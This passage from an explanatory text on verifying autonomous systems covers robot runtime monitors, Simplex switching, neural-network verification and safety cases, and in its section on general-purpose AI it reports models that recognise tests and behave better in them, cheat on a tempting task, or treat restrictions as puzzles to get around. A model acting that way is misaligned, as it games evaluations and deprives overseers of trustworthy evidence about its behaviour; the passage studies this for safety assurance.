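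Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much monitoring slowed a server that returned short lists of Fibonacci numbers. The median slowdown was a factor of 6.5. With one client and one server, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The slowdown is large mainly because the actions did almost nothing, and a few milliseconds hardly matter on a five-metre drive. But the monitor approved every event without evaluating a requirement, and the client sent one goal at a time, so a monitor that checks requirements on a busy robot could add more delay.

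Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) monitored a drone's battery system, in which one node sent the charge level and another summarised it as a status. Status messages often reached the monitor before the charge levels they were based on, which caused frequent wrong verdicts in every run. Sorting the messages by publication time removed all the errors, but the monitor had to wait until every channel held at least one message. The battery sent 25 readings a second, and one channel stayed empty until about the 60th reading, so some early verdicts came roughly two seconds late. In that time, the yard robot travels two metres. Waiting can also cause a deadlock if the monitor holds back a message that a node needs before it can send the one the monitor is waiting for.

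### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, monitored an assumption behind a proof rather than the requirement. Their service robot drove along a lane while an obstacle came towards it. They modelled both in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and verified that the robot never collides while moving (passive safety). The proof depended on the robot's assumption about the obstacle's maximum speed.

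They then translated the model into Python by hand and ran it in a robot simulator. They always set the robot's assumed maximum obstacle speed to 0.2 m/s. If the monitor detected a faster obstacle within a certain radius, called the reaction area, the robot began to brake. They varied the radius and the obstacle's real maximum speed, and counted collisions.

When the obstacle kept to the assumed speed and the radius was large enough, the robot stopped in time, as the model checker had shown. It collided when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle kept to the assumed speed, and when the obstacle was much too fast, even if the radius was large. But the robot did stop in time at some obstacle speeds above 0.2 m/s, so the monitor protected it in some situations that the proof did not cover. The test had only one moving obstacle on one lane, so it is better evidence for the principle than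 for any particular radius.

The yard robot's monitor has to measure people's speeds well beyond the clearance that the proof requires. The proof assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 m/s, so the robot needs 2.38 metres of clearance before it may accelerate. If a child runs towards it at 3 m/s and it starts braking from 1 m/s when the child is 2.38 metres away, it will still be moving at 0.35 m/s when they meet. To have stopped by the time they meet, it must start braking when the child is 3.5 metres away.

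### The Simplex architecture

A monitor for "the robot never touches an obstacle" reports a violation only when the robot touches one. Ordinary software can sometimes recover from an error by stopping and trying something else, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a physical system can't go back in time. To prevent a collision, the monitor has to intervene while the robot can still avoid one.

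The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, uses two controllers and a switch. An unproved controller, such as a neural network or a planner that changes every week, normally drives the robot. The fallback controller is simple and proved, and may do nothing except brake. Before each command takes effect, a decision module checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

Let x be the current state and K a set of recoverable states. Every state in K is safe, and the fallback, once it takes over in K, never leaves K. Write Reach(x, u) for all the states that the model can pass through in the next ε seconds if the robot carries out command u. The unproved controller may act only if

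Reach(x, u) ⊆ K.

Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Suppose the robot starts in K. If the decision module allows the command, every state until the next check is in K. If it rejects the command, the fallback keeps the robot in K. The robot is therefore in K at the next check, where the same argument applies. By induction, the robot stays in K throughout the run, and every state in K is safe.

The conclusion holds however the unproved controller chose u, even if it picked commands at random or an attacker chose them. The monitor checks only the execution under way, but the proof about the monitor, the fallback and the model covers every execution that the model allows. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, prove a similar theorem for a slightly looser condition, which lets the system pass through safe states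 outside K as long as it is back in K at the next check. In their simulations of a small power grid, switching to the fallback kept the voltage safe even when they attacked the neural network that controlled it.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module execute correctly. The guarantee also covers only safety, so if the unproved controller outputs only dangerous commands, the robot will stand still.

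### Computing the switching condition

For the robot on a straight line, with full braking as its fallback, K is the set of states that satisfy the invariant v² < 2bd. Damare and colleagues describe such a set with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive on the recoverable states and that the fallback never lets fall to zero. Here we can use

h = 2bd − v².

Their method predicts h one cycle ahead from its current value and its rates of change, subtracts a bound on the prediction error, and switches to the fallback if the result is not positive. It also checks that the system stays within its physical limits during the cycle. If the robot has acceleration a, then h changes at the rate −2v(a + b), and that rate itself changes at −2a(a + b). All higher derivatives are zero, so the prediction is exact:

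h after ε seconds = 2bd − v² − 2v(a + b)ε − a(a + b)ε².

Requiring this to be positive and dividing by 2b gives

d > v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv).

For a = A, this is the braking rule, so the test that allows the proved controller to accelerate is also the test a Simplex switch needs for any other controller.

The monitor can also use the formula to avoid some unnecessary braking. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.654 metres to spend the next cycle accelerating at 0.5 m/s², 0.6 metres to spend it holding its speed, and 0.549 metres to spend it braking gently at 0.5 m/s². When the robot is 0.62 metres from a crate, the monitor can reject a request to accelerate but still let the robot hold its speed.

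Few robots have such a simple formula. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder method, which shrinks K by the furthest the state can move in one cycle and switches when the robot leaves the smaller set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead calculates the reachable states while an autonomous car drives. It encloses the possible positions of the car and of other vehicles in boxes, and switches if the car's boxes overlap an obstacle or another vehicle's boxes. This adapts to the situation, but according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such calculations are a burden for small onboard computers.

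Engineers can also choose the wrong K. A fallback that steers a robot back to its planned path may be stable, meaning the robot always ends up on the path, but still take a route that passes through a wall. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the general point that stability is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and builds the safety limits into the region where the fallback may take over.

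### Deriving a monitor from the proof

People who list a proof's assumptions by hand may forget one. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives the conditions to monitor from the model itself. The monitor compares two successive samples, the previous state x and the current state x⁺, and checks whether the model could have gone from one to the other. In differential dynamic logic, the condition is

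⟨robot⟩ x = x⁺,

where ⟨α⟩G means that G is true after at least one run of the hybrid program α. The safety proof covers every run of the model. If the monitor finds that each observed step is such a run, the drive so far is one of the executions that the proof covers. The monitor can't show that the model includes every real behaviour (R ⊆ M), but it can check the behaviour that the robot actually shows.

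A robot can't evaluate this condition directly ten times a second, because it contains open choices and differential equations. A theorem prover converts it beforehand into ordinary arithmetic and proves that the conversion is correct. For the braking model, the monitor accepts a new acceleration a⁺ if

a⁺ = −b, or v = 0 and a⁺ = 0, or a⁺ = A and the braking rule holds.

It accepts the motion over the last t seconds if

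t ≤ ε, v⁺ = v + at ≥ 0 and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2.

If the controller's choice fails the test, the monitor replaces it with full braking before the command reaches the motors. If the motion fails the test, something in the robot or the yard differs from the model, and the robot also brakes. Mitsch and colleagues derived such a monitor for their robot in two dimensions. It also checks that no obstacle exceeds the assumed speed and that the chosen curve fits the robot's speed.

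No real robot satisfies the equations for v⁺ and d⁺ exactly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore derive monitors with tolerances for sensor error and for disturbances such as wheel slip, and prove that these monitors still guarantee safety.

### One late control cycle

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.7 metres from a crate. The braking rule requires about 0.654 metres, so the controller accelerates. Then another program occupies the processor, and the next control cycle starts after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1. The rule would have required 0.815 metres for a cycle that long.

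When the controller finally runs, the monitor correctly detects the overrun (t > ε) and triggers full braking, but too late to prevent a collision. By then, the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s and needs 0.605 metres to stop, but has only 0.49 metres left. It hits the crate at about 0.48 m/s.

To prevent the collision, the monitor needs a limit on the length of the *next* cycle before it allows the robot to accelerate. If cycles can last 0.2 seconds, the engineer must use 0.2 in the rule, which keeps the robot an extra 16 centimetres from obstacles. Alternatively, a separate hardware timer can apply the brakes whenever 0.1 seconds pass without a new command. The robot then begins to brake at 1.05 m/s and stops almost 5 centimetres from the crate. In this example, the brakes must take hold within 0.129 seconds of the decision to accelerate, which leaves 29 milliseconds for the timer and brakes to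 respond.

The timer must not depend on the overloaded processor, or it may be late too. The value of ε must also include the time that monitoring takes. If a monitor added 8 milliseconds to every cycle, the required distance would increase by about 1.3 centimetres. That is a small increase at this speed, but if the designer left it out, the proof would not cover the robot as built.

### Verified monitors on robots

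*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that accounts for the difference between the exact numbers in a ModelPlex monitor and the rounded ones in a running program. VeriPhy compiles the monitor and the fallback to machine code and produces proofs that connect the code to the original model.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, used VeriPhy for a simulated car that drives along arcs from one waypoint to the next. The monitor allows a command only if it would keep the car within a set distance of its path and within its speed limits. Otherwise, the car brakes as hard as it can. They also proved that a car following these rules can always drive the rest of the way to the waypoint. They tested the monitor with several ordinary controllers in a simulator that other people had written,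 so the simulated physics did not simply repeat the assumptions of their proof.

The assumptions mostly held, but the more aggressive controllers violated them more often, and the proof does not apply when they are violated. The theorem assumes perfect sensing, and it guarantees only that the car follows its waypoints, so a planner that puts a waypoint behind a wall can still cause a crash.

There is less evidence from physical robots. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) ran verified monitors on ordinary robot hardware, but the robot drove slowly in a straight line, and their model allowed it to change speed instantly.

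### Wrong data and late warnings

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller is subject to the same sensor errors. When the laser misses a glass door, the readings still fall at exactly the rate expected from the robot's speed, so every ModelPlex check passes. The monitor can catch a sudden jump in the readings, because no motion in the model could produce it, but it can't detect a wrong reading that changes just as a correct one would.

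Converting measurements into events can introduce errors too. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor uses joint angles to determine whether the arm is folded. If the tolerance is too wide, the monitor will register the arm as folded when it isn't, then correctly apply its rules to that false event. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires engineers to verify this conversion separately.

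Even with accurate data, a monitor may detect a problem only after the problem has begun to do harm. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish bad commands from unexpected motion. The monitor can replace a bad command before it has any physical effect, and they prove that the robot then remains safe. The monitor can detect unexpected motion only in the next sample. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the robot safe if it had taken over when the deviation began, which is before the monitor can detect it.

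Wet concrete is a bad case because it weakens the fallback itself. Suppose the robot has accelerated to 1.05 m/s and begins full braking 0.551 metres from a crate, exactly the distance it should need to stop. On wet ground, it slows at only 0.5 m/s². The monitor can detect this after a tenth of a second, but the brakes are already fully on, and the robot hits the crate at about 0.74 m/s. A brake test at the start of each shift, with plenty of room, would have revealed the weak brakes in time. Without such a test, the engineer has to allow for weak brakes from the start. According to the original ModelPlex paper, if nobody knows how far the real system may depart from the model, a monitor can still trigger the earliest possible response, but it can't guarantee safety.

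### Switching too often

A fallback that takes over needlessly also does harm. If the yard robot brakes hard every few minutes for no reason, people will walk into it from behind, and its owner may turn the monitor off. The wrong verdicts in the drone's battery system would have caused needless stops in a robot that stopped at every reported violation.

Control can also pass back and forth rapidly. After stopping near a crate, the robot satisfies the braking rule again if it has just 4 millimetres of clearance, since it could accelerate for one cycle and still stop. An unproved controller that kept commanding forward motion would make the robot jerk towards the crate in tiny steps. Damare and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away: the fallback must be unlikely to be needed again for several cycles. If the condition required room for ten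 cycles of acceleration, the yard robot would need 0.375 metres of clearance to set off again.

The fallback can control the robot safely for any length of time, so the condition for returning control needs no safety proof. Damare and colleagues use a rule of thumb, since a condition that guaranteed control never returned too early might leave the fallback in control longer than necessary.

### When stopping is unsafe

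Because an aircraft can't stop in the air, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16, Auto GCAS, rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. The recoverable states are those from which this manoeuvre clears the terrain, so the monitor has to account for the ground ahead as well as the aircraft's speed and height. The same survey mentions another design, in which the onboard computer keeps calculating safe escape routes and the aircraft can always return to the latest one. This design doesn't require verifying the backup controller in advance.

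Ground robots can face the same problem, because passive safety allows a robot to stop in a forklift's path. Suppose the yard robot has to cross a forklift lane. If standing in the lane counts as unsafe, the robot cannot recover by braking from any state in which full braking would leave it in the lane. It must either never enter the lane or have a second fallback that drives it to the far side. The proof of that fallback has to assume a working motor and a clear space beyond the lane, which the braking proof did not.

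*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how to combine two fallbacks for a car. One is designed to complete a safe manoeuvre, such as reaching a stopping place, and the other only to avoid collisions. Each has its own switching condition with a margin, so that the fallback takes over while its guarantee still applies. The yard robot's decision module would have to choose between them before the robot enters the lane, because braking in front of a forklift may be as dangerous as driving on.

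## Components learned from data

The yard robot's monitor can brake for a running child only if something on the robot detects the child. If the robot relies on a camera, the detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the network on examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Both kinds of verification are harder because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like.

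A proof needs a specification, and no one can write a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian in this image". If someone could, the robot could use that formula instead of the network.

Testers can manage without a formula because people can judge single images. But even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 settings each, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. Most of these images are noise that no camera would record, and nobody has a list of the rest. Code coverage doesn't help because a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Testing with a single photograph can therefore give full statement coverage.

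### Bounds through a small network

Engineers can still prove some things about a network, because it is only arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Suppose developers have trained a very small network to choose the robot's acceleration y from its speed v and its distance d from an obstacle. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

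h₁ = ReLU(v + d − 1.5)

h₂ = ReLU(v − d)

y = h₁ − h₂.

At 1 m/s or more, the braking rule forbids the robot to accelerate when an obstacle is 0.6 metres away or nearer. The engineers therefore want to prove that y < 0 whenever v is in [1, 2] and d is in [0, 0.6]. A verifier can push these intervals through the layers with the rules of abstract interpretation:

v + d − 1.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1.1]

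v − d lies in [0.4, 2], so h₂ lies in [0.4, 2]

y lies in [0 − 2, 1.1 − 0.4] = [−2, 0.7].

The upper bound is positive, so the calculation doesn't show whether the property holds. The bound is too loose because it combines h₁ = 1.1, which occurs only at 2 m/s, with h₂ = 0.4, which occurs only at 1 m/s. The verifier therefore splits the speed range in half and repeats the calculation, which lowers the upper bound to 0.2 in each half. Splitting each half again lowers it to −0.05 in all four quarters. The quarters cover every speed from 1 to 2 m/s, so the property holds.

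A better verifier keeps formulas as well as intervals, and splits on whether a neuron's output is zero. Here v − d is always positive, so only h₁ needs splitting:

- If v + d ≥ 1.5, then y = (v + d − 1.5) − (v − d) = 2d − 1.5, which is at most −0.3.
- Otherwise h₁ = 0 and y = d − v, which is at most −0.4.

The speed cancels in the first case, and two cases are enough instead of four. But in a larger network, each neuron that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, and 300 doublings give about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use branch and bound, calculating bounds for each case first and splitting it only if the bounds don't settle it.

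Suppose the engineers also want the robot not to accelerate when it is moving at 2 m/s and an obstacle is within 1 metre. At v = 2 and d = 1, the network gives y = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the robot would speed up when it needs 2 metres to stop. The verifier returns v = 2 and d = 1 as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

### What current verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tracks formulas like those above on a graphics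 processor and combines them with branch and bound. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers check every counterexample by running it on the network, but they have no such check for a claim that a property holds. They find out that such a claim is wrong only when another tool produces a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this problem. One contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers.

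| What the network does | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Labels small photographs, using a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Recognises indoor objects for a robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays correct if the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° |
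| Labels ordinary photographs | 138 million | The label stays correct under small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

Most of the image properties describe robustness. The engineer takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and asks whether the label stays the same under every small change. For the vision transformers, a change of 1/255 is one brightness step. If each of the 3,072 values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, one proof covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. But no person could tell these images apart, and none of them shows the same pedestrian with an umbrella. Each proof also starts from a photograph that somebody chose, so the results still depend on which photographs are sampled.

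The benchmark closest to the robot's needs uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object after any small change to a 52-by-52-pixel image. Even a complete set of these proofs wouldn't show that the network finds a pedestrian it missed in the original image.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, a network labelled 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per input value for only 35%. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

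### A learned controller in a closed loop

The small network that chooses the robot's acceleration passed its first check but still crashes the robot. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, 0.6 metres from a crate, and the network chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The robot brakes in every cycle, but never harder than about 0.62 m/s², and hits the crate at 0.62 m/s. Full braking would have stopped it in half a metre.

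To find this fault, the verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the robot's speed and distance, which become its next inputs. Ladner and colleagues mention CORA, a tool that does this for problems such as whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance for a set time. The usual method alternates between bounding the network's output and applying the equations of motion. For speeds in [1, 1.1] and distances in [0.5, 0.6], the network's interval bounds give accelerations in [−0.6, −0.2]. After 0.1 seconds, the speed lies in [0.94, 1.08] and the distance in [0.391, 0.503]. The verifier feeds these intervals back into the network and continues.

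Both intervals are now wider, although the real states may not have spread that much. This over-approximation grows with every cycle, so a long run can end in bounds too loose to exclude a collision. Closed-loop verifiers therefore use shapes that represent how speed and distance depend on each other, and they split the starting states into smaller sets. Their result still covers only the cycles they computed.

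An invariant removes that limit. In one set of competition problems, the verifier must determine whether a learned safety certificate marks out only safe states and whether the controller always keeps the system inside the marked set. If both hold for every state within the bounds, the system stays safe in the model for any length of time. The networks in these problems, which include the controller and the equations of motion, have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

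Another problem concerns the stability of a drone's controller. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, because verifiers handle ReLU better than trigonometric functions. A proof applies only to this approximation, so somebody must separately bound how far the approximation departs from the real drone (R ⊆ M).

A camera makes the modelling harder still, because verification requires a description of the image the camera will produce in each state. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. The two networks combined have only these four inputs, few enough for a verifier to handle. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes scenes with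 a fuel truck if the generator never produces them.

### Statistical guarantees for perception

Engineers who can't prove a perception network correct can sometimes bound how often it makes large errors. A common method is conformal prediction, which two of the competition's tools offer for networks too large for their exact methods.

Suppose a network estimates distances from photographs. The engineers take 99 new photographs in the yard, measure the true distances and sort the network's errors by size. The 95th smallest error is 0.3 metres. The robot then takes another photograph. If it comes from the same source as the 99, the network's error on it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which would make it at most 0.3 metres.

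This argument requires no information about the network's parameters or the statistical distribution of its errors, but it does require the new photograph to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Photographs from July may not be exchangeable with those from January. The robot can also break the assumption by driving, because its decisions determine what it photographs next.

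The 95% is also an average over conditions. If 95% of the photographs are from daytime, the network could stay within 0.3 metres for 99% of those and only 19% of the night-time ones, and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but they have to think of separating them and collect enough photographs of each.

Such a guarantee is hard to combine with the braking proof. The engineers could enter 0.3 metres as the largest position error, but the proof holds only if every measurement is within that limit. Suppose the robot takes 30 photographs as it approaches an obstacle. To keep the chance of any larger error to at most 1% per approach without assuming that the errors are independent, the engineers need a chance of at most 1 in 3,000 per photograph. The method then requires at least 2,999 calibration photographs, and with exactly that number, the bound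 is the largest error among them. If the network misses a glass door in one of these photographs, the bound may be several metres and the robot will hardly move.

### General-purpose AI models

A distance estimate is either within 0.3 metres or not, but the models behind chatbots and coding agents do so many different things that nobody has a specification for most of what they do. These models are also far larger than the networks in the competition. Their developers depend almost wholly on observing behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Some developers also inspect a model's internal activity, but the results need interpretation and don't guarantee how the model will behave. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and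 colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers can't yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended.

Inference from tests assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) says that a model might behave well in a test to get released, or to avoid further training that would change it. The paper also compares the problem with psychology experiments, where people act differently because they know they are being studied.

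This raises the 3/p bound just as a camera that misses collisions does. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, testers need

n ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)p)

passes, which is 25 times as many if r is 0.96.

### How often models suspect a test

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

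That 96% should not be used as r in the formula, because considering the possibility of a test is weaker than recognising one, and the figure doesn't measure whether the model acted on the thought. It also needs to be compared with real use. If the model had the same thought in 96% of real tasks, the thought would not distinguish tests from real use. If it had the thought in only 10% of them, and tests and real tasks were equally common, 91% of the tasks that prompted it would be tests. Still, the finding means that testers can't assume, as they would like to, that the model takes the test at face value, and they now have to show that suspicion makes no difference.

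Anthropic looked for such a difference when it audited Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that investigators examined the model's internal activity in audit transcripts. A judge model scored 43% of the transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the test results.

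Experiments can measure the effect directly by changing what a model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A tester who used only the prompt with the extra line would have underestimated the cheating rate nearly fivefold. The same line barely affected the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

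OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate considerably, and naming a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that misjudges the purpose of a test may, for example, treat a restriction as a puzzle to get around.

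So testers need to measure the gap between test behaviour and real behaviour for each model, rather than assume that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. Models can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that real people were part of a simulation.

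Some models suspect they are being tested so often that testers give up on reaching a conclusion. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this suspicion in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

A proof that covers every input holds even if the system can recognise a test. This is one attraction of the approach proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Under this approach, developers of powerful AI systems would provide a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that people can audit. The result may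 be a bound on probability, such as "if the world model is right, this system causes a spill with probability at most one in a million".

In the terms used for the robot, the verifier proves M ⊆ S, or a probabilistic version of it. Much of the disagreement concerns R ⊆ M and S ⊆ W. The objection in the FAR.AI talk is harder to answer here than for brakes, because the world model of a system that deals with the public has to include people. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. They write that there is no typical human to model and that people change as they get used to a machine, for instance by cutting corners and passing closer to it. A model that fitted the workers in the yard could therefore be wrong a few months later.

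A small calculation shows how much this matters. If δ is the proved bound on harm when the world model is right, then

P(harm) ≤ δ + P(the world model is wrong).

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the total risk is about 1%, and better proofs can't reduce it.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also point out, in partial reply, that writing a formal model forces engineers to state their assumptions, which exposes the limits of the guarantee and helps them design systems that degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. A monitor can check some of those assumptions and hand over to a fallback controller when one fails. This works for an assumption about a pedestrian's speed, but much less well for harm that develops slowly or through other people's decisions, because a sensor may have nothing to measure and the system may have no equivalent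 of braking.

Critics can also point to scale. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and it was tested only on whether small changes to a photograph alter its label. Nobody has a formula for deception or is close to proving that a general-purpose model never deceives its users. Supporters can answer that the plan doesn't require a proof about the model. The AI system could instead produce something smaller, such as a controller or a program, along with a proof that a simple checker can verify. This reply is much stronger than it was in 2024. Claude has written proofs about compiled libraries for OSS-Verify, and the Linux certificate checker Keel shows that a checker can be small and proved correct.

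Even if proofs become easier to produce, people must check the world model and the specification. Leading AI systems still often write formal models that don't match the program they describe, and a program is far easier to model than a city. Keles's worry about definitions that nobody has time to examine applies even more if AI systems also write the world model and the specification.

The proposal is therefore most convincing where the system has a narrow range of outputs and engineers already understand the physics of what it controls, such as a robot's brakes or a power grid's voltage. If a model answers medical questions or advises a minister, the harm would come from what people do with the answer, and no one has a world model that could bound that harm.

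## Assembling the safety argument for an autonomous robot

The yard robot's engineers now have a proof about braking, a decision logic that passed model checking, records of test drives, and a monitor that can apply the brakes. The owner can't conclude from any one of these that the robot may drive among people, so the engineers have to combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The term in many regulations is "safety case".

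### What the argument has to contain

For a long time, certifiers judged software mainly by how it was developed and how much it had been tested. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, wanted developers to name the system's critical properties instead and argue directly that the system has them. He sets three requirements for this argument. An outsider must be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build. It must have no gaps, so developers who assume that the compiler works or that operators follow a procedure must also identify who is responsible for that. And developers must not claim more than their evidence supports, for instance by inferring full correctness from a sample of tests.

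Jackson also wants the critical property to describe the physical world, not signals inside the machine. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, which the designers had treated as equivalent to being on the ground. The wheels slid on the water without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The claim "the robot brakes when its range sensor reports an obstacle" has the same weakness, because it describes the sensor's output. A better top-level claim is passive safety, which means the robot is never moving when it touches a person or an object.

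A safety argument about code alone would leave out most of what goes wrong. Jackson cites a study in which Donald MacKenzie found that coding errors were a cause of only 3% of the fatal accidents that investigators had attributed to software.

### The ground robot, part by part

The table sets out a safety argument for the yard robot. The "Main evidence" column lists the support for each claim, and the last column lists the test or monitor that checks the assumptions behind that evidence.

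| Part | Claim | Main evidence | Remaining assumption | Test or monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | No request from the route planner can override braking | Model checking | The program follows the model | Trace validation on logs from test drives |
| Motion control | The robot is never moving when it touches anything | Deductive proof | Braking, delays, sensor errors and people's speeds stay within the proof's limits | A monitor that compares each step with the model, and a hardware timer |
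| Compiled code | The machine code applies the proved braking rule | A proof that connects the code to the model | The sensor and brake drivers work, and the processor matches its description | Tests of the whole program on the robot's own computer |
| Perception | Every obstacle within 3.5 m appears in the readings, at most 0.1 m from its true position | Errors measured in the yard | Later conditions resemble the measured ones | A second type of sensor, and trials with glass, dark clothing and poor light |
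| Hardware | The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² on dry, level ground | Brake trials | The brakes don't wear, and the ground stays dry | A brake test at the start of each shift, and a rule that the robot stays parked in the wet |
| Surroundings | The yard has no steps or slopes, and nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | A survey of the yard | The yard and people's habits don't change | Repeat surveys, and a monitor that measures people's speeds |

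The top-level claim follows from the proof about motion control, but most of that proof's assumptions are the claims about perception, hardware and surroundings. Those three claims depend on measurements, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen them.

The compiled code needs its own row because a proof about an algorithm can omit a limit of the machine. Jackson describes how Joshua Bloch found a bug in his own code for binary search, a method that others had proved correct many years earlier. The program added two positions in a list, and for very long lists the sum exceeded the largest number the computer could store. The proof assumed this never happened, which was reasonable when computers had too little memory for such lists.

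Perception is the weakest row. No number of measurements can show that *every* obstacle appears in the readings, so the claim should be a rate. If the sensors miss an obstacle in one approach in 10,000, the top-level claim must also change from "never" to about one collision in 10,000 approaches, plus whatever the other rows add.

Suppose the owner wants to use the robot in the rain, when its brakes can slow it at only 0.5 m/s². The proof still works with the new number, but the clearance the robot needs before it may accelerate when moving at 1 m/s rises from 2.38 to 4.5 metres. The monitor has to react to a child running at 3 m/s when the child is 7 metres away, instead of 3.5, so the claim about perception has to cover twice the distance and needs new measurements. If an engineer updated only the hardware row, the safety argument would no longer hold.

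### Three methods and one handover

The rows of an assurance case usually rely on different methods, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to the same requirement and investigated every disagreement between the results.

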